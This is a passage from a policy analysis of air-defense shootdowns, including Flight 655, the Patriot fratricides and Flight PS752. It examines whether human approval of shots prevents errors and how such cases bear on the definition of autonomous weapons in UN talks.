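According to OPSGROUP, Iranian investigators wrote of the errors in the chain, "If each had not arisen, the aircraft would not have been targeted." This is plausible for the misalignment, since an airliner that appeared to be leaving the airport would have looked much less threatening. It is less certain for the failed message. If the message had gone through, the center would have had seconds to answer an operator reporting a cruise missile from Iraq, on a night when the network was warning of cruise missiles.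 The center would have prevented the shot if it had compared his report with the civilian data, but it might have approved if it had accepted the report without checking.

### How much of Iran's account can be checked

Evidence from outside the Iranian government confirms that missiles hit the aircraft. Security cameras recorded two launches about 30 seconds apart, and The New York Times authenticated the footage. Missile debris in photographs posted online closely resembled the Tor-M1's missile. The Canadian team thought the debris was probably authentic, although nobody could verify where the photographs came from. The pilot of an Iranian airliner descending toward Tehran told the control tower that he had seen missiles, and the controller's surprise suggests that civilian controllers did not know about the attack.

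Iran's conduct afterward gives reason to doubt the parts of its account that nobody else can confirm. Officials denied for three days that a missile had hit the aircraft, and bulldozers cleared wreckage from the site before foreign investigators could examine it. Iran's investigation board was part of the country's civil aviation organization and treated the military's actions as outside its scope. According to PS752 Justice's *Chronology of Justice*, a timeline by the victims' families, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN aviation agency, has since adopted new rules on conflicts of interest in accident investigations, which take effect in November 2028.

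Several important links in the chain depend on Iran's word alone:

- The crew moved the vehicle 100 meters at 4:54 a.m. and lost its alignment in the process.
- The vehicle then stayed on standby until 6:07, five minutes before Flight 752 took off.
- The operator tried to report the target at 6:14:19, and the message never reached the center.
- The military assessed the risk to airliners before the missile strike on Iraq.

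The Canadian team also had no independent proof that the operator lacked approval, though it found nothing to contradict the claim. It accepted that a misalignment was likely, and its experts thought an error of 105 degrees was possible and consistent with the vehicle's technical characteristics. They were less convinced by Iran's explanation of how it happened, because a vehicle moving 100 meters would probably drive under its own power and would not normally need realigning. Transport on a trailer with the power off could cause the misalignment, but that would suggest the error dated from the vehicle's arrival around midnight.

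The standby claim matters most for judging the crew's superiors. Standby usually means the radar is off. The last departure before Flight 752 was at 5:39, so if Iran is right, the crew never saw an earlier airliner leave Tehran and appear to come from Iraq. That would have left almost no opportunity for anyone to notice the misalignment before the fatal flight.

The Government of Canada rejected this claim because an idle radar was inconsistent with the highest state of alert. If the radar was on after 4:54, the crew should have seen four other airliners take off and appear to approach from the southwest. If the misalignment dated from midnight, it should have seen nine. Under Iran's stated procedure, the crew should have reported these targets to its superiors, who should have noticed that the positions were wrong. The Canadian team concluded that the superiors had very likely missed numerous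 chances to correct the error or take the crew off duty.

That conclusion is reasonable if the radar was on, but the alert by itself does not prove that it was. The team also concluded that Iran had tracked multiple targets and could not tell airliners from threats. It relied partly on classified information, so outsiders cannot check how strong the evidence was. If the Canadian version is correct, the crew's decision not to fire at any of the earlier flights also needs an explanation. The center may have answered the crew's queries and told it to hold fire, in which case the approval rule worked until the line failed. But if the center had compared positions carefully enough to recognize the airliners, it should also have noticed the misalignment. Or the radar may have been off, as Iran says. The vehicle's recorders and the center's message logs could settle much of this, but Iran had not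 given the Canadian team access to the recorders.

The Canadian finding on intent is stronger. The team found no evidence that Iranian officials had ordered or planned the shootdown, and judged that the operator had probably mistaken the airliner for a hostile target. It also investigated suspicions about the flight's delay and about passengers who had not boarded, and found that neither was connected to the attack. The team could not rule out intent because it had no access to Iranian witnesses. But it had intelligence from Canada and its allies, and it had little reason to overlook evidence of a deliberate attack, since its government was publicly demanding that Iran accept responsibility.

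### Proceedings in Iran, Canada and The Hague

Iran's judiciary announced in April 2023 that a military court had convicted ten members of the armed forces. The commander of the Tor-M1 received the longest sentence, 13 years, and the others received between one and three. In Canada, Justice Edward Belobaba of the Ontario Superior Court ruled in May 2021 that the missile launches were intentional and amounted to terrorism. He later awarded C$107 million plus interest to the families of six victims. Iran did not defend the case, so nobody challenged the families' evidence, and the families needed a finding of terrorism to overcome Iran's immunity from lawsuits. The ruling is therefore weaker evidence of the operator's intent than the forensic team's report, published a month later. In June 2024 another Ontario judge found the airline liable because it had not shown that it assessed the risk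 properly before takeoff.

Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom took Iran to the ICAO Council in January 2024, accusing it of violating the ban on using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Iran objected that the four countries had not negotiated properly first, according to Perepechko's *UIA Flight PS752 Crash. Iran appeals court decision to consider case*. The Council rejected Iran's objections on 17 March 2025, according to Fakty's *Сбитие самолета МАУ* (2026), and Iran's appeal to the International Court of Justice a month later paused the ICAO case. The four countries filed their joint response on 27 March 2026, Interfax-Ukraine (2026) reported. The court has extended its deadlines for another round of written arguments, according to the International Court of Justice's *Appeal relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council under Article 84*. Iran has also challenged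 the court's jurisdiction in a separate case about the 1971 Montreal Convention on crimes against civil aviation. The appeal concerns whether ICAO may hear the dispute, so it will not settle why the operator fired. Iran's claim that he acted without permission may not help its defense much either, because a state is generally responsible for its soldiers' acts even when they disobey orders.

### Closing the airspace

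At 3:40 a.m., two and a half hours before Flight 752 took off, the US Federal Aviation Administration barred American airlines from Tehran's airspace, citing the "potential for miscalculation or misidentification." Ukraine was not on the notice's distribution list, and the Government of Canada found no sign that the airline or the pilots knew how much the danger had increased. Iran issued no warning for the Tehran area. Its controllers stopped using the four western routes at about 5:15, three hours after Iran's missile strike on US bases in Iraq, and it issued the formal notices about its western airspace after the crash.

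Iran defended its decision to let Flight 752 fly by pointing out that it had managed air traffic safely during the eight-year war with Iraq. Its military reviewed the risk after the shootdown and still concluded that the flight had been safe. The Canadian team replied that the shootdown had proved Iran's judgment wrong. This is not a strong argument by itself, because an accident can happen even when the risk was correctly judged to be low. The team's better argument was that the IRGC had placed missile units under the airport's flight paths because it thought the area might be attacked, which is hard to reconcile with a low risk of misidentification. Iran had also cleared the western routes because there would be too little time to redirect airliners during an attack, and the same was true near Tehran.

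Closing the airspace would have protected Flight 752 regardless of the vehicle's alignment, the radio link or the operator's willingness to wait, because no airliner would have been there to misidentify. It would barely have weakened the defense, since crews could still have fired at real attackers, and with less reason to hesitate. Passengers and airlines would have borne the disruption. Nine flights, including Flight 752, left the airport between the missile strike and the shootdown, and a closure would have delayed them and diverted arriving aircraft.

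A longer closure is harder to justify. Tension had been high since Soleimani's death five days earlier, and a country cannot stop all flights whenever an attack is possible. A closure before the strike on Iraq might also have warned the United States of an attack. Neither problem applies to the hours just after the strike, when the attack was already public and Iran expected a quick response. Javad Zarif, then Iran's foreign minister, later described keeping the airspace open as both a technical and a political decision.

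On 25 December 2024, Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 was approaching Grozny, in southern Russia, while Russian air defenses were responding to Ukrainian drones. The damaged aircraft crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau, Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard. President Vladimir Putin said in October 2025 that two Russian missiles had exploded close to it. Soon after the crash, Dmitry Yadrov, the head of Russia's aviation agency, had said officials activated a plan requiring all aircraft to leave the Grozny area immediately. Such an order gives little protection to an airliner already within range of the missiles, so officials have to close the airspace early enough to keep airliners from entering it.

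## What three failures can and cannot prove about human authorization

The effect of human approval on a shot depends on what the machine would have done without it. Patriot's software had labeled the Tornado and the F/A-18 as missiles, so in automatic mode it would have fired at both if its launchers were ready. The answer is less clear for the two airliners, because people rather than software decided they were hostile.

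### What the machine would have done alone

Crowe noted in his endorsement of the Department of Defense investigation that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. Whether Aegis would have fired on its own therefore depends on the criteria officers would have given it. If they had limited it to descending aircraft, or to aircraft with hostile radar emissions, it would not have fired at Flight 655, which was climbing and gave off no such emissions. If they had set it to fire at any aircraft from Iran that kept approaching and ignored warnings, it would have shot the airliner down, perhaps sooner than Rogers, who held fire at 20 miles because his ship had picked up no emissions that matched a fighter's.

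A rule that spared every aircraft with a civil transponder code would also have saved the flight. But American crews had seen Iranian military aircraft use all the unencrypted modes and sometimes follow airline routes, so an attacker could have exploited such a rule.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), an experiment with US Army cadets, says that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the Vincennes crew rejected its output. This overstates what Aegis did, because somebody still had to infer from the correct altitude and transponder code that the aircraft was an airliner.

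The Tor-M1 near Tehran showed Flight 752 approaching from the wrong direction, and its operator concluded that the target was a cruise missile. An automatic rule that treated anything approaching from Iraq as hostile would have led to the same mistake, but one that excluded climbing targets flying at an airliner's speed would probably have prevented it.

| Aircraft | The machine's error | The machine alone | What people added |
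|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 655 | None in altitude or civil code | Depends on the criteria | A false label and a false descent, but also a delay from 20 miles to about 10 |
| Tornado | Labeled a jet as a missile | Would have fired | Probable approval, without new information |
| F/A-18 | Showed a missile that did not exist | Would have fired | A standby step, then an order that undid it |
| Flight 752 | Showed the wrong direction | Depends on the criteria | The hostile identification and two unauthorized launches |

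Human decisions led to worse outcomes than a well-designed automatic rule would have in the two airliner cases, and to no better outcomes than automatic fire would have in the two Patriot cases. But the airliner comparison relies on hindsight, because a careful designer who knows how an accident happened can always write a rule that would have prevented it. The officers who would have written the rule in 1988 had ordered their ships to treat every track from Iran as an assumed enemy.

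### When approval prevents more wrongful shots than it causes

A simple formula separates the errors that people stop from the ones they introduce. Let *e* be the share of harmless tracks that the machine shows as hostile, *v* the share of those errors that people stop, and *a* the share of harmless tracks that the machine shows correctly but people engage anyway.

If the machine fires by itself at everything it shows as hostile, it wrongly engages *e* of all harmless tracks. If a person decides, some of the machine's errors still get through, which adds *e*(1 − *v*), and the person makes some errors of his own, which adds (1 − *e*)*a*. Wrongful shots per harmless track are then:

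*e*(1 − *v*) + (1 − *e*)*a*

Subtracting this from *e* leaves *ev* − (1 − *e*)*a*, the number of wrongful shots approval prevents per harmless track. Approval therefore helps only if *ev* exceeds (1 − *e*)*a*.

Suppose the machine shows one harmless track in a thousand as hostile (*e* = 0.001) and people stop 90 percent of those errors (*v* = 0.9). In a million harmless tracks, the machine alone would fire wrongly 1,000 times. The result with human approval depends on *a*:

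| *a* | Machine errors that people let through | People's own errors | Wrongful shots per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.0009 | 100 | 899 | 999 |
| 0.002 | 100 | 1,998 | 2,098 |

The gain from human approval vanishes once crews engage about 9 in 10,000 of the harmless tracks that the machine had shown correctly. A crew can therefore catch nine out of ten machine errors and still do more harm than good, because it handles far more correct tracks than false ones. This limit falls as the machine improves. If the machine misidentifies only 1 in 10,000 harmless tracks, approval stops helping once the crew engages about 9 in 100,000 of those shown correctly.

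Designers can hold *a* at zero by building a launcher that fires only when the software shows a track as hostile and a person also approves. Approval can then only reduce the number of wrongful shots. However, the launcher also won't fire at an attacker that the software misclassifies as friendly, even if the crew recognizes the threat.

The formula also leaves out how many real attackers a crew stops. An operator who refused every shot would have a perfect score (*v* = 1, *a* = 0) but defend nothing. Anyone using the formula to judge a crew also needs to know what share of real attackers the crew refuses to engage.

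### How well the cases fit

The Tornado shootdown fits the formula best because the software showed a harmless aircraft as hostile, and a person who could have stopped the shot probably approved it.

The F/A-18 shootdown is a poor test of human authorization, because the tactical director never had a separate chance to refuse the target before the launch. If Hawley is right that interference created a false track, the case also doesn't belong in a count of harmless aircraft that the software mislabeled.

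Flight 655 looks like an error of type *a*, since the machine showed the correct altitude and civil code and people fired anyway. But the ships had a standing order to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". If that label counts as showing the track as hostile, *e* was close to 1 for aircraft leaving Iran, and crews had to overrule the label for every airliner they tracked. The schedule for 3 July listed ten civil flights from Bandar Abbas alone, most to other Iranian cities. On this reading *v* must have been high, because the ships had let the earlier flights pass. The shootdown can count as evidence that people erred despite correct data or as a rare failure of a human check that usually worked, depending on what "shown as hostile" means.

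Flight 752 falls between the categories, because the operator had the correct distance and speed for the aircraft but the wrong direction. There were also two possible vetoes, the operator's own and the coordination center's, but he could not reach the center.

### Why most alarms could have been false in 2003

Even an accurate machine produces mostly false alarms if real attackers are rare enough. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles in Iraq amid some 41,000 coalition flights. The board's public summary doesn't give Patriot's error rates, but suppose for illustration that it detected 99 percent of the missiles and raised a false alarm on 0.1 percent of the flights. It would then have raised about 9 true alarms and 41 false ones, so only about 18 percent of its alarms would have been real.

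There could be more tracks than sorties, however, because several batteries could track the same flight, and a battery could lose an aircraft and pick it up again under a new number, or show a track where there was no aircraft. If the 0.1 percent rate applied to each of the board's roughly 2.5 million possible observations, there would have been about 2,500 false alarms. For there to be only 41, the software's error rate would have to be about one in 60,000 observations.

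A crew that knew only 18 percent of alarms were real might still be right to fire. With 41 false alarms for every 9 real ones, firing on every alarm makes sense if letting a missile through is more than about 4.6 times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft. Commanders in 2003 were worried about chemical warheads, so a crew could have believed that letting a missile through was that much worse. A low share of real alarms is therefore a reason to look for more evidence before firing, but only sometimes a reason to hold fire.

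That evidence helps less if it shares the machine's errors. Suppose a different type of sensor confirms 95 percent of real missiles and only 2 percent of false alarms. It would confirm about 8.5 real alarms and 0.8 false ones, so 91 percent of the confirmed alarms would be real. If the confirmation came instead from another Patriot radar that repeated 80 percent of the false alarms, it would include about 33 false ones, and only about 20 percent of the confirmed alarms would be real. The Patriot crews near Karbala may have agreed because their radars shared errors in this way.

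Frequent false alarms also change how people behave. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) studied people searching sonar images for underwater mines with recognition software. They note that designers tune such software to accept more false alarms so that it misses fewer targets, and that many false alarms may reduce operators' trust. In air defense, a distrustful crew would reject more false tracks but might also ignore a real missile.

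The 2003 record does not show how often crews stopped a false alarm. The two wrongful shootdowns in 41,000 sorties could have happened because the software raised two false alarms and crews stopped neither, or because it raised 20 and crews stopped 18. In the second case, the software would be much less reliable and the crews much better at catching its errors.

### The cases are known because they failed

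The main objection to drawing a general claim from all three cases is that any wrongful shot a person could have stopped is, by definition, one that the person did not stop. A collection of shootdowns therefore makes human approval look useless whether people caught 1 percent of the machine's errors or 99 percent.

A collection of failures can disprove the claim that a person's approval is enough to prevent a wrongful shot. From Patriot, Aegis and civilian examples, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita concluded that a human in the loop "cannot prevent all accidents or errors." One well-documented accident is enough to support that conclusion. The cases can also show how approval fails, but not how often, because that requires knowing how many times it was tested.

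According to the Vincennes investigation, US ships in the region issued 150 radio challenges to aircraft between 2 June and 2 July 1988, including 125 to Iranian military aircraft and only 2 to airliners. At least 1,775 airline flights passed through the Oman control center in the week ending 13 July. If traffic in June was similar, the ships challenged very few of the airliners in the area, and people were good at leaving ordinary flights alone.

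The figures also help explain the mistake. Nearly all the aircraft that ships had reason to challenge were military. The ships challenged seven Iranian F-14s in about the two weeks before the shootdown, and none in the first half of June. A crew going by recent experience would have expected an unresponsive aircraft from Bandar Abbas to be military.

However, a challenge is a radio warning, so the 150 challenges cannot be counted as vetoes without knowing how many of the aircraft a crew seriously considered shooting down. Most of them were Iranian military aircraft, so holding fire avoided a fight with Iran rather than the death of an innocent crew. The airliners that nobody challenged were mostly easy cases, and they do not show how people handle a track that the system has wrongly marked as a threat.

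In a few documented cases, people held back in harder circumstances. On 2 July, the day before the Vincennes shootdown, the USS Halsey warned away an Iranian F-14 that its crew considered potentially threatening. Rogers himself decided to wait at 20 miles, although he fired about three minutes after asking permission to engage. Before the Flight PS752 shootdown, the Tor-M1 crew may have let at least four other airliners pass, if its radar was on.

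Caution can also cause accidents. On 8 June the USS Halyburton repeatedly challenged an aircraft landing at Dubai. A British Airways flight answered, followed the ship's instruction to turn, and immediately came close to colliding with another airliner. Dubai's air traffic controllers protested formally, and the American embassy apologized. The ship's crew did not fire, so anyone counting only wrongful shots would record the encounter as a success.

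A fair sample would also include attacks that crews failed to stop. An Iraqi aircraft attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake in May 1987, and commanders afterward told their crews that they did not have to be shot at before firing. In April 1988 the USS Wainwright fired at and damaged an Iranian F-4 that had ignored repeated warnings and kept approaching. Anyone who looked only at these two incidents might conclude that crews should fire sooner.

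### Why successful vetoes go unrecorded

When an operator doubts a hostile label and waits, the aircraft usually flies on and the label may change by itself. He may never learn whether he was right. Even if he logs the event, he may record only that he dropped or reclassified a track.

It is also hard to decide what to credit when a mistaken shootdown is avoided. If a crew waits 20 seconds and the software then corrects the aircraft's label, the crew's patience and the software both played a part, but an observer would see the same thing if the crew was merely slow. Crews have little reason to report such events, since a report could draw attention to faulty equipment or to how close they came to firing. Armed forces also keep much of their air-defense data secret.

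A useful record would list every harmless track that the system showed as hostile, what the operator did about it and what the track turned out to be. Without one, researchers have turned to experiments, where they know the right answer and can count every decision.

### Experiments on overruling machine advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to judge from an aircraft's shape whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify it.

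In each round, participants first gave their own answer. In most rounds, they then got advice and could change their answer or keep it. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. They decided at random whether the advice was right or wrong.

Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. This includes rounds in which the advice agreed with them, so they must have changed their answers more often when it disagreed. After AI advice, people who had got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect practice score.

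The predicted rate of switching after AI advice was highest, at 25 percent, among people with a moderate background in AI, compared with 20 percent for those with the least and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. Advice from a human analyst described as well trained led to the most switching, so adding a second person to an approval chain can lead to the same kind of deference.

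The 23 percent figure does not measure *v*, because it counts switches to a correct answer the same as switches to a wrong one. The cadet experiment by Kahn and colleagues comes closer to measuring it. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with the 702 participants in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

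In the easier rounds with AI advice, participants could check the answer against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds, and the public sample did so in 9.0 percent. Both figures include rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice score. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 and 15.0 to 21.3, do not overlap.

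This puts *v* at about 0.92 for cadets and 0.82 for the public, but both values are probably too high. Kahn and colleagues counted a participant as following wrong advice only if he changed his answer to match it. They did not count someone who was wrong from the start and kept his answer after the AI agreed with him, although in an air-defense crew he would have approved the shot. The number of rounds in their analysis suggests that the total still included these cases.

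Cadets identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, and the public sample 52 percent, which is little better than guessing. If those scores carried over to the test and nobody abandoned an answer that the AI had confirmed, cadets would have ended with the right answer in about 69 percent of the wrong-advice rounds (77 minus 8), and the public in about 34 percent (52 minus 18). This rough calculation suggests that much of the cadets' advantage came from identifying aircraft better, and only part from resisting bad advice.

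The same counting problem affects the finding that both groups often rejected correct advice, in 44 percent of the rounds for cadets and 45 percent for the public. These figures probably include rounds in which participants already had the right answer and so had nothing to change. Otherwise, because the AI was right in only about half of the rounds, people would have rejected almost nine out of ten pieces of correct advice.

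Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It might be in a real unit, but in the survey the advice was randomly right or wrong under both descriptions, so the description could not help anyone spot an error. The researchers also suggest that training made the cadets less susceptible, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it, and the three years between the two surveys make the effect of training harder to isolate.

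Other experiments differ in how much deference they find. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked participants to tell enemy fighters from civilians in uncertain images. A robot then disagreed at random, and participants reversed their identifications. A physical robot had no more influence than one on a screen, though people trusted the most humanlike virtual robot slightly more than the least humanlike one.

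In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, no participant who got advice from a robot mentioned following it blindly. Several wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals. But people can sincerely report that they used their own judgment even when the machine influenced them to change their minds. The study also concerned ethical decisions, and an operator who distrusts a machine on whether killing is right may still trust it to recognize an aircraft.

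### From the laboratory to a trained crew

Soldiers who operate air-defense systems have far more practice than survey participants, which should help them notice a wrong label. The cadets' results also suggest this, but cadets have little or no experience at a Patriot or Aegis console. Other features of the experiments make overruling the machine easier than it is in combat.

One difference is that participants got wrong advice about half the time, while an air-defense crew may see hundreds of correct labels before a false one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more such errors with automation that is constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies.

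An earlier experiment, *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, came somewhat closer to an operator's experience. Participants chose which enemy targets to engage, first without help and then for 50 trials with advice that was always right. They then did 200 trials in which 40 recommendations were wrong. Participants' genes were related to how susceptible they were to bias, so *v* may vary within a crew whose members have had the same training. But the advice in those 200 trials was still wrong one time in five. At the error rate of one in a thousand used above, a participant would need 40,000 trials to see 40 errors.

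In the aircraft experiments, participants committed to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas a Patriot operator sees the machine's label first. Participants could see most of the evidence for themselves and were not under fire.

The published cadet results also combine two errors with opposite consequences in air defense. Accepting a wrong "enemy" label can kill a friendly crew, while accepting a wrong "friendly" label lets an attacker through. Only the first error counts toward *v*. The experiments are good evidence that some people give up correct judgments when a machine disagrees, and that skill at the task reduces this, but they do not provide a value of *v* usable for a missile battery.

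### What makes a veto likely to work

A person can stop a false track only if information that could expose the error exists outside the machine's picture, and the person has time to get it, recognizes what it means, and is free to act on it. If each of these four steps succeeds 90 percent of the time once the earlier ones have, *v* is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. If any step never succeeds, *v* is zero however good the others are. The figures are again illustrative, but they show why a remedy can work for one unit and do nothing for another.

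The Vincennes had less independent information than its advanced equipment suggests. American ships in the Gulf had only one VHF radio, which they kept on the distress frequency, and retuning it could take more than an hour. The crew therefore could not follow ordinary air traffic control, including the routine position report that the pilot of Flight 655 made at about the time of the launch. Ships had first received airline schedules on 28 June, and the flight took off 27 minutes late, which made the timetable a weaker check.

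Some of the ship's tests could not distinguish an airliner from an attacker. The Vincennes warned the approaching aircraft by illuminating it with fire-control radar, but airliners do not normally carry equipment that detects such a signal, so a lack of response was not evidence that the aircraft was hostile. Crowe also noted that civil air corridors covered more than half of the Gulf and that an attacker might choose to fly in one.

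According to Crist, Rogers had less than a minute to make his final decision, and the crews in the Tornado and Flight 752 cases had about as long. Participants in the aircraft experiments managed with 7 or 10 seconds because the evidence was already in front of them, but a missile crew has to spend part of its minute getting evidence from elsewhere.

Crews need to practice the distinction they will have to make. In a May 1988 exercise off the Philippines, the Vincennes crew had to pick out 17 attacking aircraft among ordinary air traffic. The crew relied mainly on Mode 4 replies to separate friendly aircraft from attackers. Airliners never answer on Mode 4, so success in that exercise did little to prepare the crew for Flight 655.

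An operator can have good evidence and still approve the shot if his orders or his fears leave him no freedom to refuse. American captains in the Gulf were told in their orders, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." They were also warned that the most serious threat was a suicide attack by a craft that would seem to be behaving normally until it struck. A captain who took that warning literally could not treat normal behavior as a reason to hold fire, even though it was most of the evidence that Flight 655 was harmless.

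## How the cases are used in the debate over regulating autonomous weapons

Many definitions of an autonomous weapon cover only systems that select and engage targets without human intervention. They usually exclude a system if a person approves each shot, however little that person could check. A treaty with such a definition could regulate a battery that fires by itself but exempt one whose operator approves whatever the screen shows. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers.

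### Which of the four shootdowns would count

The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* says the "definitional core" of an autonomous weapon is the capacity to select a target without human intervention, because this separates such weapons from decision-support tools. By this test, only the F/A-18 shootdown clearly involved an autonomous weapon, and only if Hawley is right that the Patriot batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. People ordered the shots at both airliners, and a person probably approved the shot at the Tornado.

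The US military classifies a weapon partly by how its operator uses it. *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a US statement to the UN talks, describes a missile that can recognize enemy tanks. If the operator identifies a specific tank and fires at it, the missile is semi-autonomous. If the operator sends the same missile to loiter over an area without choosing a tank, it may be autonomous. Under this approach, a Patriot battery becomes an autonomous weapon when its crew switches it to automatic mode.

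The UN expert group on these weapons chose a different test in September 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the key words in the group's characterization were "is capable of", according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. A system's purpose and primary function do not matter. Taken literally, the test covers a Patriot battery even while its crew approves every shot. It might also cover the Vincennes, which used the Aegis system. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, lists Aegis among the systems that can fire without a person pulling the trigger for each shot.

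| Shootdown | Classified by how the crew used the system | Classified by what the system can do |
|---|---|---|
| Flight 655 | Not autonomous | Probably autonomous |
| Tornado | Probably not autonomous | Autonomous |
| F/A-18 | Autonomous, if Hawley is right | Autonomous |
| Flight 752 | Not autonomous | Depends on whether the Tor-M1 could fire automatically |

The capability test leaves some room for argument. In den Bosch distinguished between a group of targets that personnel have determined themselves, such as a particular formation, and a category within which the system chooses. A government could argue that a crew approving one track at a time has also determined its own targets, and that the test therefore doesn't cover its system.

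The verbs used to define an autonomous weapon also matter. According to the Lieber Institute, the experts debated for two years whether to include "identify" alongside "select" and "engage." Crews of the early Patriot could set identification and firing modes separately. If a definition covers only machines that do all three tasks, a military could have a person identify targets, let the launchers fire automatically and claim that the battery falls outside the definition.

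An earlier UN draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), uses all three verbs but closes a different gap. A system can count as autonomous under this draft even if a human operator set the target parameters. This rules out the Cove article's argument that human intent behind the settings keeps a human "in the loop."

### Air defense as a precedent

Bode and Watts argue that the debate has concentrated on future weapons and neglected what air defense already shows about human control. They catalogued 28 air-defense systems, used by at least 60 countries, and examined how upgrades had changed them. The catalogue covers short-range weapons that protect a ship or base, systems that defend a wider area, and defenses against ballistic missiles. Because they relied on open sources, they judged the room left for human control indirectly, from how quickly a system responds and how many targets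 it can track or engage at once.

In their history, the operator's role shrank as attackers became faster. Naval gunners in the Second World War tracked aircraft by hand, even when the gunsight corrected their aim. Supersonic aircraft and better missiles left less time for human decisions. After Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat in 1967, the US Navy developed Phalanx, a shipboard gun system that can destroy incoming missiles automatically.

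Bode and Watts describe the operator's role with a five-level scale based on the work of the robotics professor Noel Sharkey:

1. People deliberate about a specific target before attacking.
2. People choose from a list that a program suggests.
3. The program selects a target and needs a person's approval.
4. The program selects a target, and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. The program selects and attacks without human involvement.

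They argue that approval can turn into a time-limited veto when a system runs at machine speed. An operator may indeed be able to examine very little in a few seconds, but the two arrangements still differ. If he freezes, a system that needs his approval holds fire, while one that gives him only a veto attacks.

Bode and Watts examine the three cases along with the missile shootdown of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014. They attribute the loss of meaningful human control to the speed of the systems, the complexity of their tasks and the demands on their operators. They call the operator's remaining role minimal but "impossibly complex." Hawley's view of the Patriot operator is similar.

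Their larger claim is that decades of using air-defense systems have made the operator's reduced role seem normal, although governments never openly debated it. They define norms as understandings of what is appropriate that guide behavior, and they believe this unspoken norm undercuts the effort to write a stricter standard into law.

### From accidents to norms

An accident can show how an operator failed, but evidence for a norm, meaning what governments consider appropriate, has to come from what officials wrote and did before and after it. After these accidents, officials often treated the operator's weak position as a fault. For example, Crowe wanted clearer displays on Aegis ships and a second officer to confirm important reports, and the Defense Science Board called for more operator control of Patriot.

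Bode and Watts acknowledge that the failures led to some tactical changes, but say the failures did not prompt a more fundamental reassessment. The Army's record partly supports this, since Pentagon testers still found Patriot training inadequate more than a decade after 2003. However, an army can neglect a problem because of cost or its personnel system without thinking the result is proper.

The airliner cases don't fit the description of the operator as a passive supervisor either. The crew of the Vincennes labeled the aircraft, reported its altitude, warned it and fired. The Tor-M1 operator judged the target himself and launched twice. The Patriot cases fit that description much better. The catalogue's indirect measures are also hard to interpret, because a faster system may leave its operator more of the available time.

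The exemptions people make for air defense are better evidence of a norm than the accidents are. Bode and Watts quote a 2020 publication in which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty, wrote that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control." Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require a five-second human decision window before an autonomous lethal attack, but would exclude time-critical defensive systems. When Turkey said it was ready to accept the UN experts' text, it recorded its view that the text does not require constant direct human control and allows autonomous self-protection within limits a person has authorized.

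Even advocates of stricter rules exempt air defense, so a limited human role probably does seem acceptable there. The campaign exempted these systems because they work within tight parameters in fairly controlled environments, attack munitions rather than people, and let a person override them. Someone can accept those reasons and still reject the same role for an operator choosing targets in a city. Bode and Watts therefore have better support for a norm within air defense than for its spread to other weapons.

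The cases weaken the argument for exempting weapons that attack only munitions. Patriot was used in 2003 to stop missiles, but it also killed allied airmen, so any such exemption should depend on evidence that the weapons can recognize munitions.

### The case for ordinary repairs

The findings about these accidents do not by themselves show that a wider definition of autonomous weapons is needed. The Tornado had a faulty IFF transponder, and the Patriot battery that shot it down used overly broad criteria for identifying missiles. The Tor-M1 that shot down Flight PS752 was misaligned and operating near an open airport. Better equipment, safe return corridors, training and airspace closures address these problems directly, and none of them requires first deciding whether Patriot is an autonomous weapon.

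Russia made a general argument of this kind at the preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Its delegate said international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already applies fully to weapons that use AI. He saw no convincing reason for additional restrictions and wanted states to decide for themselves what form human control should take.

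Existing law also provides for weapons reviews, in which a state checks before fielding a weapon whether the law would prohibit some or all of its uses. A reviewer could have asked how reliably Patriot distinguished aircraft from missiles. But prewar tests had already shown that it did this unreliably, and the problem went unfixed. To make a difference, a legal review would have needed the power to delay the system or limit its use.

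Ordinary repairs therefore address the causes of the accidents well, but they do less about the reasons known problems persisted. A treaty might give other governments grounds to ask whether a country had fixed those problems. Its effect would depend on militaries sharing information about air defense, which they usually keep secret.

### Whether to rely more on the machine

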